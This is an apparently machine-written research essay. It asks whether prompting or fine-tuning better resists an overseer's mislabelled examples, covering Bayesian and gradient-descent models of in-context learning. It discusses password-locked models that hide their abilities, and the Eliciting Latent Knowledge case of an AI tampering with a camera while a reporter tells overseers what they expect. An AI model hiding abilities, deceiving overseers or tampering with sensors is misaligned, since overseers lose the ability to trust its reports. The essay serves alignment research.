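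This is good evidence against relying on a prompt to filter out human mistakes, but it doesn't show which method is better, because Wen and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the 48 human-labelled pairs. With labels so close to chance, fine-tuning might well have done no better. They did fine-tune a model on labels from GPT-4o, another imperfect source, and it scored 77.0%, close to its result with gold labels.

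### Abilities that a prompt doesn't bring out

Prompting has another weakness, unrelated to wrong labels. Examples in a prompt may not change a model's usual behaviour, even when the model can do better. Greenblatt and colleagues built this problem into their password-locked models, which had about 7 billion weights. These models imitated the poor answers of a much weaker model unless given the password, and the researchers tried to recover the good answers without it.

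Prompting failed in the mathematics task, where accuracy stayed low with between one and ten worked examples in the prompt. With the password added, accuracy was high unless there were so many examples that the prompt had to be cut short. A guessed password worked only when it was almost identical to the real one, and two standard tricks for getting round a model's training had no effect.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability in tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest this is because a full solution gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. Judging claims true or false is closer to the multiple-choice case. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also restored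 the ability in the others.

These demonstrations were good, but an overseer with unreliable labels can't guarantee that. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead used demonstrations from an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the fine-tuned models outperformed that Llama model but in many cases stayed well below their own hidden ability. Adding more of the same demonstrations did not close the gap. So fine-tuning can elicit ability that prompting does not, but the quality of the supervision still limits how much.

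The test is also harder on prompting than most real cases would be. The researchers deliberately trained the multiple-choice model to answer badly even after a correct example, and they warn that locked models are a poor way to judge prompting methods. Fine-tuning created the lock, so more fine-tuning may easily undo it. In a toy task, models that had the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as many demonstrations. The researchers had also just trained the model to show the hidden ability. An ability that a model has never been rewarded for using may be harder to draw out by either method.

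### How unequal the comparisons are

The experiments differ greatly in how many examples each method received:

| Experiment | Examples in the prompt | Examples for fine-tuning | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 16 | Random corruption |
| Burns and colleagues, seven language tasks | 5 | Thousands | A weaker model |
| Wen and colleagues, Alpaca | 160 | 2,048 | Individual annotators |
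| Wen and colleagues, author gender | 48 | No human-labelled run | Individual annotators |
| Greenblatt and colleagues, mathematics | 1 to 10 | Up to 512 | None, or a weaker model |

Having only five labels makes prompting more vulnerable than fine-tuning to random errors, but may make it less vulnerable to systematic ones. If an overseer makes random errors on 30% of claims, about one prompt in six will contain more wrong labels than right ones, and only about one in six will have all five right. Over thousands of fine-tuning examples, the correct labels are practically certain to be in the majority. But if the errors come from a misconception, five examples may include just one or two of them, too few to suggest a rule, while thousands of examples will make the rule easy to learn. The experiment by Burns and colleagues has this difference in the number of labels, so adding more to the prompt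 could shift its result in either direction.

Even when both methods get the same number of examples, the result depends on that number. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) measured this with correct labels on simple tasks such as naming antonyms and capital cities. Prompting scored 42.4% with one example, 77.7% with four, 89.3% with 16 and 89.6% with 32, while LoRA fine-tuning was still improving at 32. A comparison at 16 examples therefore measures prompting near its best but fine-tuning before it has stopped improving. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, also using correct labels, found that methods based on fine-tuning often overtook prompting between 10 and 100 examples.

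An overseer with 2,000 labels may just want to know which method does best with as many as it can use, even if a prompt has room for only 160. But a test of whether prompts are inherently better at resisting errors has to give both methods the same number of labels. The published comparisons mostly address the first question, but people often cite them as if they addressed the second.

Pretraining may also have favored prompting. Burns and colleagues point out that their models' pretraining data probably included many of the tasks, for instance as science questions on internet forums. They conjecture that this helps prompting more than fine-tuning, since a prompt should work best when it resembles text that the model already predicts well. If they are right, prompting would do relatively worse on knowledge that no one has written down in question-and-answer form, which is the knowledge most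 wanted from a model that surpasses people. They left testing this to future work.

The available evidence on this point is indirect. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise image models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. The students did much better than AlexNet, so a weak overseer can draw out knowledge that a model has never seen expressed as an answer. Those models couldn't be prompted, so the experiment supports fine-tuning but doesn't compare it with prompting. Wen and colleagues argue that memorised test questions are unlikely to explain their own results, partly because their Llama models scored near chance without examples. That is evidence against the models having memorised the answers in that exact form, but it doesn't rule out the milder familiarity that Burns and colleagues have in mind, which might become useful only once a few examples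 have made the task clear.

Prompting is also sensitive to details other than the labels. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the texts of examples while making sure that every label was still correct. Accuracy often fell substantially, most of all in smaller models and on harder tasks. A comparison between correct and wrong labels in prompts therefore has to use the same texts for both, or part of the difference may come from the texts. Fine-tuning has its own arbitrary settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier studies that fine-tuned for only one pass, or for two to five, and another that fine-tuned a different, larger model than the one it prompted.

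### An experiment that would settle it

A fairer test is not hard to describe, using the running example of claims that a model judges true or false:

1. Take one base model and 1,000 training claims, on a subject where the model scores about 90% after training on gold labels. Label the claims in three ways: correctly, with random errors on 300 of them, and with 300 errors that follow a common misconception. The two faulty sets are then equally accurate.
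2. Give both methods the same claims and labels, in sets of 16, 128 and 1,000, and draw each of the smaller sets many times. A model with a long enough context window can take all 1,000 in its prompt.
3. Try several wordings and orders for the prompt, and several learning rates and numbers of passes for fine-tuning. Choose among them using only the overseer's labels, because a real overseer has no others.
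4. Test both on new claims, and report accuracy separately for those the overseer would get right and those it would get wrong. Include the model's score with no examples, and each method's score with gold labels.

The fourth step matters because PGR alone can mislead when the methods differ in accuracy with gold labels. Suppose the overseer is right on 70% of claims, and both methods reach 78% with its labels. If prompting reaches 82% with gold labels and fine-tuning reaches 90%, prompting has recovered 8 of 12 points, or 67%, and fine-tuning 8 of 20, or 40%. Prompting looks much better at preserving the model's knowledge, even though both methods are equally accurate. The separate scores would show whether they also make the same mistakes.

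The first step has precedents, at least for prompting. Wen and colleagues compared a model's self-generated labels with randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy, and the random errors did considerably more harm. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) changed only the labels in the prompt of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and equally accurate labels gave worse results when they fitted together less well. An overseer's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how its labels will work in a prompt, and Li and Cai showed the same for fine-tuning. Comparing prompting and fine-tuning with only random errors could thus lead to the wrong conclusion about which does better when the overseer has a misconception.

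Choosing the subject is harder. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* uses invented formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, and this avoids any head start from pretraining. But a model has no latent knowledge of a newly invented language, so the task measures learning instead of elicitation. Better candidates would be claims that follow from facts the model knows but that no one is likely to have written down. Canavan and colleagues add that the usual datasets make elicitation too easy, since they tend to have balanced labels, no feature more salient than truth, and only questions with definite answers. Every existing technique they tried without reliable labels for the task did significantly worse when they removed these conveniences. The claims should therefore include some where the popular or politically favored answer differs from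 the true one.

### The closest recent work

Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, come nearest among recent studies. They used the same examples for every method, repeated most experiments with five random draws, and searched for good settings for each trained method. With correct labels, prompting and LoRA performed about equally well in Llama models. Prompting scored 41.2% and LoRA 40.1% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and they scored 50.4% and 51.7% respectively on hard reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, on simpler language tasks, LoRA did much better, scoring 42.8% to prompting's 35.6%. This matches the pattern that Burns and colleagues saw, with prompting catching up in more capable models.

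Lu and colleagues then replaced correct options with wrong ones in up to 75% of the examples. They compared ordinary prompting with prefix tuning and a hybrid of their own, but did not test LoRA here. Prefix tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a set of vectors that the model processes as if they came from earlier text. The hybrid starts from the vectors that the model computes for the examples in its prompt, then trains them on those same examples. While training on each example, it hides that example's label so that the model can't copy it.

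The hybrid was the most accurate of the three at every level of corruption, both on MMLU and on the simpler tasks, so training the prompt on wrong labels did not make it worse than leaving it alone. However, MMLU questions have four options, so when 75% of the labels are wrong and the wrong ones are spread evenly, each option is equally likely to be marked correct and the labels carry no information. Any advantage at that level must come from something else, such as the format or the kind of question.

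The hybrid also made better use of additional examples. On eight reasoning tasks with correct labels, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score with prompting fell from 48.7% with 25 examples to 46.5% with 100, while the hybrid's rose from about 55% to 62%. Comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning may therefore give different results with 100 examples than with 16, even when all the labels are correct.

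Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning and tested what the models could infer from it. In-context learning could generalise more flexibly overall, although fine-tuning did better in some cases than earlier work had suggested. Their study was not about wrong labels. If the finding carries over to them, in-context learning could either help or hurt, because a model that draws more inferences from a correct example may also draw more from a mistaken one.

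The two studies that gave both methods equal numbers of wrong labels, by Wang and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, used random errors. For the consistent errors that an overseer with a misconception would make, the evidence on each method still comes from separate experiments.

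## Why would a prompt and a weight update treat the same error differently?

Even without a direct comparison, we can infer that ideal versions of in-context learning and fine-tuning would treat an overseer's errors similarly. Given enough labels, both should tolerate random errors and reproduce systematic ones. They differ in how many labels this takes and in how strongly the model's pretraining counteracts it.

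### Examples as evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes that a model uses the examples in a prompt to infer which of the concepts it learned in pretraining applies. A concept here is what the sentences of a document have in common, such as their subject, their format and the order in which they give information. For instance, an encyclopaedia biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the opening sentences that the document is a biography. A prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian" supports the same inference, so the model completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

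In Bayesian terms, the model's prediction is an average over concepts $c$, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(y \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad p(c \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(c)\; p(\text{prompt} \mid c).$$

The prior, $p(c)$, is the probability of the concept before the model processes the prompt. The likelihood, $p(\text{prompt} \mid c)$, is how well the concept predicts the prompt.

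Suppose a prompt holds 20 claims, and the overseer has labelled 14 of them correctly. To keep the sum short, let the model consider only two concepts, "the labels state the truth" and "the labels state the reverse of the truth", and let it assume that labels fit the right concept 70% of the time. The first concept gives these labels a probability of $0.7^{14} \times 0.3^{6}$, and the second gives them $0.3^{14} \times 0.7^{6}$. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the labels provide in favour of truth:

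$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{14-6} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{8} \approx 880.$$

Each wrong label cancels one right label, which leaves a surplus of eight right labels and odds of 880 to 1 in favor of truth. If all 20 labels had been right, the odds would have been about 23 million to 1. The six errors remove most of the evidence, but 880 to 1 still gives truth nearly all the weight, so the errors don't harm the answers.

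A post by the Stanford AI Lab uses this account to explain why Min and colleagues found that random labels in prompts hurt performance so little. Random labels remove the pairing of texts with labels as evidence, but the model can still identify the concept from the texts, the set of label words and the format. A classifier trained from scratch learns only from that pairing, so it can't learn the task from random labels.

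Xie and colleagues prove that, as examples accumulate, such a model's predictions approach the best possible predictions of the labels that would come next in the prompt. They assume that the concept behind the prompt appeared in pretraining, and that each example's evidence for that concept outweighs the noise created by the unnatural jumps between unrelated examples. Under these assumptions, if a misconception generates the labels, the model will converge on the misconception.

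To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents from five concepts and trained small networks on it. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with their length, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when the corpus contained only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts not in the corpus.

Large models don't seem to be so limited. The Stanford post cites a test in which GPT-3 learned to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports with almost perfect accuracy, though this mapping is unlikely to have appeared in its pretraining data. The post suggests the model might combine operations it has already learned, such as swapping and copying. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one can describe almost any new rule as a combination of old ones.

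### A rule that fits better than the truth

The calculation with two concepts left out the possibility that matters most when errors are systematic. Suppose the six mistakes are all popular misconceptions, and the model has a third concept available, "what the overseer would say". This concept fits all 20 labels, and the model expects it to predict each one with a probability of 95%. Compared with truth, the odds it gains from the labels are

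$$\frac{0.95^{20}}{0.7^{14} \times 0.3^{6}} \approx \frac{0.36}{0.0000049},$$

or more than 72,000 to 1. After only five labels, one of them wrong, the odds are $0.95^5 / (0.7^4 \times 0.3)$, or about 11 to 1.

Whether the model then follows the overseer depends on the prior. If pretraining made truth 100 times as probable as the overseer's rule, truth is still ahead by 9 to 1 after five labels. The overseer's rule overtakes it at around eight labels and is ahead by about 725 to 1 after 20. More examples can therefore make prompting worse, and an experiment that stopped at five would not show this.

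The correct labels also favour the overseer's rule, which predicts them with 95% probability, while truth predicts them with only 70%. Each correct label therefore multiplies the odds for the overseer by 1.36, and each error multiplies them by 3.17. The model does worse if it assumes that truthful labels are more reliable. At 95% reliability, the correct labels no longer favour either concept, but each error multiplies the odds for the overseer by 19, so six errors give odds of 47 million to 1.

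None of this applies to random errors. No rule predicts which claims an overseer will mislabel by accident, so a model that predicts what the overseer would say can do no better on those labels than a model that predicts the truth.

### What a classifier learns from noisy labels

Now give the same labels to a training program. Let $p$ be the probability that the correct label for a claim is "True", given everything a classifier can tell from the claim, and let the overseer enter the wrong label at random with probability $e$. The overseer's label is "True" either because that is correct and the overseer got it right, or because "False" is correct and the overseer got it wrong:

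$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p).$$

If the classifier gives "True" a probability of $s$, its expected cross-entropy loss is $-[\,q \log s + (1-q)\log(1-s)\,]$, which is lowest at $s = q$. With unlimited data, then, an ideal classifier learns $q$ instead of $p$. Subtracting one half from both sides of the first equation shows what this does to its verdicts:

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

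As long as the error rate $e$ is below one half, $q$ is on the same side of one half as $p$, so the classifier prefers the same answer as it would with perfect labels. With 30% errors, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.54.

Real fine-tuning falls short of this ideal because data are limited. At an error rate of 30%, the classifier's margin in favor of the right answer shrinks to 40% of its original size. For claims that were already close to a toss-up, detecting the smaller margin takes about six times as many examples ($1/0.4^2 \approx 6$).

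The other problem is memorisation. A classifier that has learned the right answers and gives them a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 on the overseer's labels, while one that has memorised every label, including the wrong ones, has a loss of zero. So even after the classifier has found the best general rule, repeated passes over the same examples still reward it for learning the individual errors.

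Fine-tuning on too few examples can give poor results even when every label is correct. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on eight correctly labelled examples. The model scored 49% on film reviews and 42% on news topics, compared with 75% and 69% when fine-tuned on 512 examples. They attributed the low scores to overfitting.

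When errors are systematic, the error rate depends on the claim. It might be 1 for popular misconceptions and 0 for everything else. The average can still be 30%, but for the misconceptions $q = 1 - p$, so the classifier with the lowest loss gives the overseer's wrong answer. More data and fewer passes bring the classifier closer to reproducing these errors, and theorems on refining an overseer's labels show a similar limit.

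An ideal prompted model and an ideal classifier therefore respond to each kind of error in the same way. In practice, a prompted model reads its labels only once, so it can't memorise errors over repeated passes. A prompt also usually holds far fewer labels than a fine-tuning set, which may keep evidence for the overseer's rule from building up. A prompt long enough to hold thousands of labels would lose this second advantage.

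### In-context learning as gradient descent

A rival account holds that a prompt is a training run in disguise. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, start from a linear model that predicts $y = Wx$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error over $N$ examples changes its weights by

$$\Delta W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,x_i^{\top}, \qquad r_i = y_i - W x_i,$$

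where $r_i$ is the gap between the label of example $i$ and the model's prediction for it.

They show that a single attention layer can make exactly the same change to its prediction without the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions. The layer adds to the new example's position what the altered weights would have added, while its own weights stay the same.

One can see what this means for wrong labels by starting from $W = 0$. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then

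$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^{\top} x),$$

which is a vote among the labels, weighted by how similar each example is to the new one. If the labels are +1 and −1 and a share $e$ of them are wrong at random, the expected vote shrinks by the factor $1-2e$, just as the classifier's margin did. So this account also predicts that prompting will tolerate random errors and follow systematic ones. It adds that a wrong label should do most harm when its example resembles the question, which fits what Long and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues observed. However, a model that simply copied labels from similar examples would show the same pattern.

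The evidence for the account is strong in toy settings. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer of this kind on regression problems, its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly. But they expected the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and the details are disputed even for regression. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers implement a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

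Shen and colleagues object that these experiments train networks specifically to solve regression problems from examples, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. They compared prompting LLaMA-7B with fine-tuning it on the same one to eight examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch ignores the order of the examples, but the prompted model's output varied with the order. It varied much more than the output of models fine-tuned with two common variants of gradient descent that can be sensitive to order. The ten most probable next words also overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts that differed only in the order of their examples.

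These results make it unlikely that prompting amounts to fine-tuning the whole model. They don't rule out gradient descent on some small part of the network, because the researchers could test only a few of the possible parts.

Dherin and colleagues showed mathematically that a prompt has the same effect as a small edit of the weights. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to the designs behind Gemma, Llama and Mistral models and to networks of many layers. With the edited weights and no prompt, Gemma 3 models produced almost exactly the same output as the original models did with the prompt. But the researchers calculate each edit by first running the model with the prompt and recording the activations the edit must reproduce, and infinitely many other edits would work equally well. The equivalence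 therefore does not show that a model learns from a prompt by gradient descent, or predict how it treats wrong labels.

Experiments on real models also give evidence against the Bayesian account. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of its data carries no information. Suppose such a learner has seen some coin flips and gives heads a probability of 0.7 on the next one. Its prediction for the flip after that will depend on the next result, but the average of its two possible predictions, weighted by the probabilities it gives to those results, must still be 0.7. Language models violated this property in three experiments, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

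Their result rules out exact Bayesian inference of that kind, but not necessarily a looser version. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, the order of the examples can matter because the model treats the prompt as one continuous document. Reordering the same four examples changed the accuracy of their artificial networks by 10–40%. So the odds calculated above are a reasonable guide to which way labels push a model, but not to how far.

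### Recognising a task and learning one

Some of the disagreement disappears if in-context learning is really two abilities. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call them task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies the task from the texts and the label words, without using the pairing between them, and then applies what it already knows:

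$$p_\theta(y \mid x, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the example pairs, so wrong pairings affect what it learns. They can't affect pure task recognition, which doesn't depend on how inputs and labels are paired.

To separate recognition from learning, Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets under three conditions. A model can use both abilities when the labels are correct, but only recognition when they are random, and only learning when they are abstract, such as numbers that the researchers reassigned to the categories for every prompt.

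With random labels, accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 was already about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled examples. With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many examples they saw. The largest models improved steadily with more examples, and with 32 they did better than with random labels. On the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with abstract labels rose more slowly.

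This accounts for much of the dispute over the 2022 random-label experiment. Pan and colleagues point out that Min and colleagues mostly tested models with at most 13 billion weights and 16 examples, where recognition dominates and the pairing of inputs with labels matters little. It also implies that the most capable models, given long prompts, will be the most exposed to an overseer's errors. Pan and colleagues admit, though, that apparent learning could be a more advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern of pairs to a concept from pretraining. The Bayesian account would then still explain it.

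*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) shows how the ability to retrieve a familiar rule and the ability to learn one from the prompt could both come from one Bayesian calculation. In its mathematical model, pretraining tasks fall into clusters of similar linear rules. Examples in the prompt change how much weight the model gives to each cluster, and they also shift the centre of each cluster towards the rule that fits the prompt. The first effect dominates when there are few examples, so the model retrieves a familiar rule. With many examples, the second effect takes over and the model fits the labels in the prompt.

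The theory predicts that a few wrongly labelled examples should reduce the model's error, because their texts and format are enough to retrieve the right rule. As the prompt grows, the error should start to rise again, because the model begins to fit the wrong labels. Lin and Lee report that this happened in Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Llama 2 and GPT-4, and they suggest that earlier studies missed it because their prompts were too short. Of the predictions discussed here, this one is the most directly relevant to an overseer.

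The two abilities may also interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured both throughout pretraining and found that they compete, and that in-context learning is worse when they compete more strongly. If so, a model's resistance to wrong labels could depend on how long it was pretrained as well as on its size.

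### How fast the evidence adds up

The odds of 72,000 to 1 assume that the twentieth label counts for as much as the first. Bigelow and colleagues, whose persona experiments showed behaviour changing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, found that it doesn't. They describe the log odds of the target concept after $N$ consistent examples as

$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the log of the prior odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ controls how quickly additional examples lose influence. Turning log odds into a probability produces the S-shaped curve. Their full formula has another term for steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. When they fitted it at some steering strengths and predicted behaviour at others, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98. It also predicted how many examples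 the model needed before the persona took over, with a correlation of 0.97.

This discount considerably changes the results of the running example. In the table, the odds again start at 100 to 1 for truth, and 30% of the labels are misconceptions, or as close to 30% as whole numbers allow. The last column uses an arbitrary $\alpha$ of 0.5, so 100 labels count as 10.

| Labels in the prompt | Wrong labels | Odds if every label counts in full | Odds with the discount |
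|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Truth, 9 to 1 | Truth, 35 to 1 |
| 10 | 3 | Overseer's rule, 3 to 1 | Truth, 17 to 1 |
| 20 | 6 | Overseer's rule, 725 to 1 | Truth, 8 to 1 |
| 100 | 30 | Overseer's rule, overwhelmingly | Overseer's rule, 3 to 1 |

The discount moves the tipping point from about eight labels to about 68, so a few-shot prompt would be safe but a many-shot prompt would not. It also weakens helpful evidence, reducing the odds for truth over reversed truth from 880:1 to less than 5:1.

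The formula fits well, but it has four adjustable parameters, and Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages over many prompts in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Their examples all pointed the same way, so applying the formula to a mixture of right and wrong labels is an extrapolation. Evidence can also grow without limit in the formula, whereas Kossen and colleagues found that the effect of flipped labels levelled off before the prompt was full.

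In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues propose putting fine-tuning on the same scale, with the log odds of a concept equal to the sum of a prior, a shift from fine-tuning and a shift from the prompt. They gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as first-person answers to questions. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time, and the change again followed an S-shaped curve.

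They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 such facts and tried to undo the effect with a prompt full of ordinary assistant answers. The prompt recovered 68% of the alignment the model had lost after two passes of fine-tuning, but only 14% after five, as measured by answers to unrelated questions. In models fine-tuned for one or two passes, using only four or eight ordinary answers made the Hitler persona more likely. They think this happened because the question-and-answer format resembled the training data. If an overseer's errors behave like a persona, correct examples in a prompt could offset a little fine-tuning on wrong labels, but not a lot.

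Their evidence is consistent with a common scale but doesn't establish one, because they had not yet fitted a single model to both methods. The experiment also used no wrong labels, only facts that pointed to a particular speaker.

### What each method carries over from pretraining

In the accounts so far, pretraining gives the model a prior that labels must overcome. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that prior is equally strong in both methods by studying inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a learner to prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples.

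The task was to sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two groups with the meaningless names "Baz" and "Rud". When the pairs are plotted as points, a straight line separates the groups, and the researchers could set its angle. They gave Llama-3-8B the same examples in the same order both in prompts and through fine-tuning, with up to 200 examples per group. Before fine-tuning on each larger set, they reset the model to its original weights.

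The two methods learned at similar speeds and reached similar accuracy, but they made different mistakes. The prompted model's boundary was biased towards a 45-degree line, which corresponds to judging which of the two numbers is larger. The boundary was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60 degrees. With few examples, the prompted model also tended to give a pair the same label as any pair in the prompt that shared a number with it. Some of the same angles were also easier for fine-tuned models, but their bias towards 45 degrees was weaker.

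The prompted model could also treat the order of the examples as the rule. When the labels "Baz" and "Rud" strictly alternated, it gave each pair it was asked to label the next label in the alternation, even if the prompt had already given that pair the other label. An overseer who alternates true and false claims could cause this by accident. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

The contrast was sharper inside the network. By the middle layers, fine-tuning had grouped the activations into two opposite clusters, one for each label, and most other differences between inputs had faded. Prompting preserved much more of this variation. LoRA reduced the collapse but did not eliminate it, and the same contrast appeared in Qwen3-8B. Confavreux and colleagues think their results fit inference from pretrained priors better than literal gradient descent, but they caution that they have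 shown only a correlation between the activations and the biases.

The study used only correct labels, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning on an overseer's mistakes erases the features a model needs to recognise the truth. It also measured overall similarity, and a probe can still read features that such a measure barely reflects. Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning on weak labels made the correct answers easier for a probe to recover.

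The stronger prior in prompting could help or hurt, depending on which rule it favours. In an example from Mallen and colleagues, an overseer accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Hardly any text follows that rule, so a prompted model should have trouble finding it, while fine-tuning could teach it with enough examples. But the belief that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon fits a concept that appears often in pretraining, "what people commonly think", and a modest number of labels might be enough to select that concept.

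Some indirect evidence supports the first half of this prediction. Berczi and colleagues could not induce a persona with up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, which came from an earlier fine-tuning study. They suggest that such facts don't point to any coherent character in the pretraining data. But in experiments by Wei and colleagues, the largest Codex model learned an arbitrary numerical rule from its prompt, so a model may still pick up a rule from a prompt even when the rule is unfamiliar.

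## What happens when the overseer's errors follow a pattern?

When an overseer's errors follow a pattern, a model can fit the labels better by predicting the overseer's answers than by giving the right ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the best-known version of this problem.

### Why a model might imitate its overseer

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan the AI could carry out, and the AI chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. The AI could therefore choose a plan that tampers with the camera or replaces the diamond with a fake, because the video would still show a diamond on its pedestal. To predict that video correctly, the network must represent the tampering somewhere. The developers therefore add a second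 component, the reporter, which takes the network's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on answers from people who have watched the videos.

This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts what the network represents about the diamond into an answer. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. But if a convincing fake is on the pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

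Suppose people mislabel a share $\varepsilon$ of the training questions in ways that the human simulator can predict, and each answer that differs from its label adds 1 to the loss. The direct translator then has an average loss of $\varepsilon$ and the human simulator has a loss of zero. Developers can try to offset this by adding a penalty $R$, for example for complexity, with a weight $\lambda$. The direct translator has the lower total loss only if

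$$\lambda\,(R_{\text{simulator}} - R_{\text{translator}}) > \varepsilon.$$

In the running example, an overseer with misconceptions mislabels 300 of 1,000 claims, so the penalty on imitation has to outweigh 300 mistakes.

Perfect labels would not solve the problem either. With $\varepsilon = 0$, both reporters fit the labels equally well, and the result depends on which one training tends to find first. Christiano and colleagues consider this the more fundamental difficulty and spend most of their report on it. They argue that a training method that favours the direct translator on perfect labels will also tolerate a small share of errors. For example, if 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be safe. This argument does not cover an overseer who is wrong 30% of the time, though a model might tolerate more errors in practice.

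Comparing several overseers doesn't reveal a mistake that they all share. Li and Cai write the labels of overseer $j$ as the truth plus an error, $g_j = f + e_j$. For any pattern $h$,

$$g_j = (f + h) + (e_j - h),$$

so the same labels are equally consistent with a different truth and a different set of errors. If $h$ is a misconception common to all the overseers, it leaves no trace in their disagreements. Li and Cai construct two opposite sets of facts that would lead two overseers to give exactly the same labels. In one set, a student trained on the first overseer's labels beats that overseer, and in the other it does worse. Without any correct labels, no procedure can reliably tell which case it is in, however much unlabelled data it has.

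### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only if the model has the knowledge to recognise that its answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues count a failure only when this holds, the model understands the question, and the answer is clearly wrong. They exclude borderline cases and questions on which the model has no more knowledge than the overseer.

To keep the analysis simple, they also assume that both the network and the people reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. They accept that real networks are messier but doubt that this would make honesty easier to train. They look for the worst case. One researcher proposes a way of training the reporter, another describes a plausible situation in which it would fail, and one such situation is enough to reject the proposal. Their argument therefore shows that ordinary training could produce a human simulator,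 but not how likely this is. An experiment in which a model stays truthful doesn't refute the argument, but it helps estimate that likelihood.

Another assumption is that training goes on long enough to find the human simulator. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, fitting the overseer's labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. They trained on limited data for one to five passes, which may partly explain why their students did better.

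The report discusses training, but prompts raise the same problem. If a prompt lists popular misconceptions marked "True", the most likely continuation is another misconception with the same label. Burns and colleagues suggest that prompting encourages a model to predict human text, while fine-tuning encourages it to output what it knows, however it learned it. This is one reason they expect fine-tuning to work better on models that surpass people. Their argument is plausible when the labels are mostly true, but fine-tuning on a misconception also rewards a model for predicting what people would say.

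### Could honesty be easier to learn?

If training favours simple solutions, it might still produce the direct translator first. The direct translator only has to locate a few concepts in the network, while the human simulator needs a complete model of how people draw conclusions.

Christiano and colleagues answer that translation may not stay simple. The complexity of the human simulator depends on how people think, which doesn't change as AI improves, but translation gets more complex as the network's concepts move further from ours. If a network represents a room as atoms, it would take many steps to translate that into the number of people in the room. At some point, translation could become more complex than a model of human reasoning.

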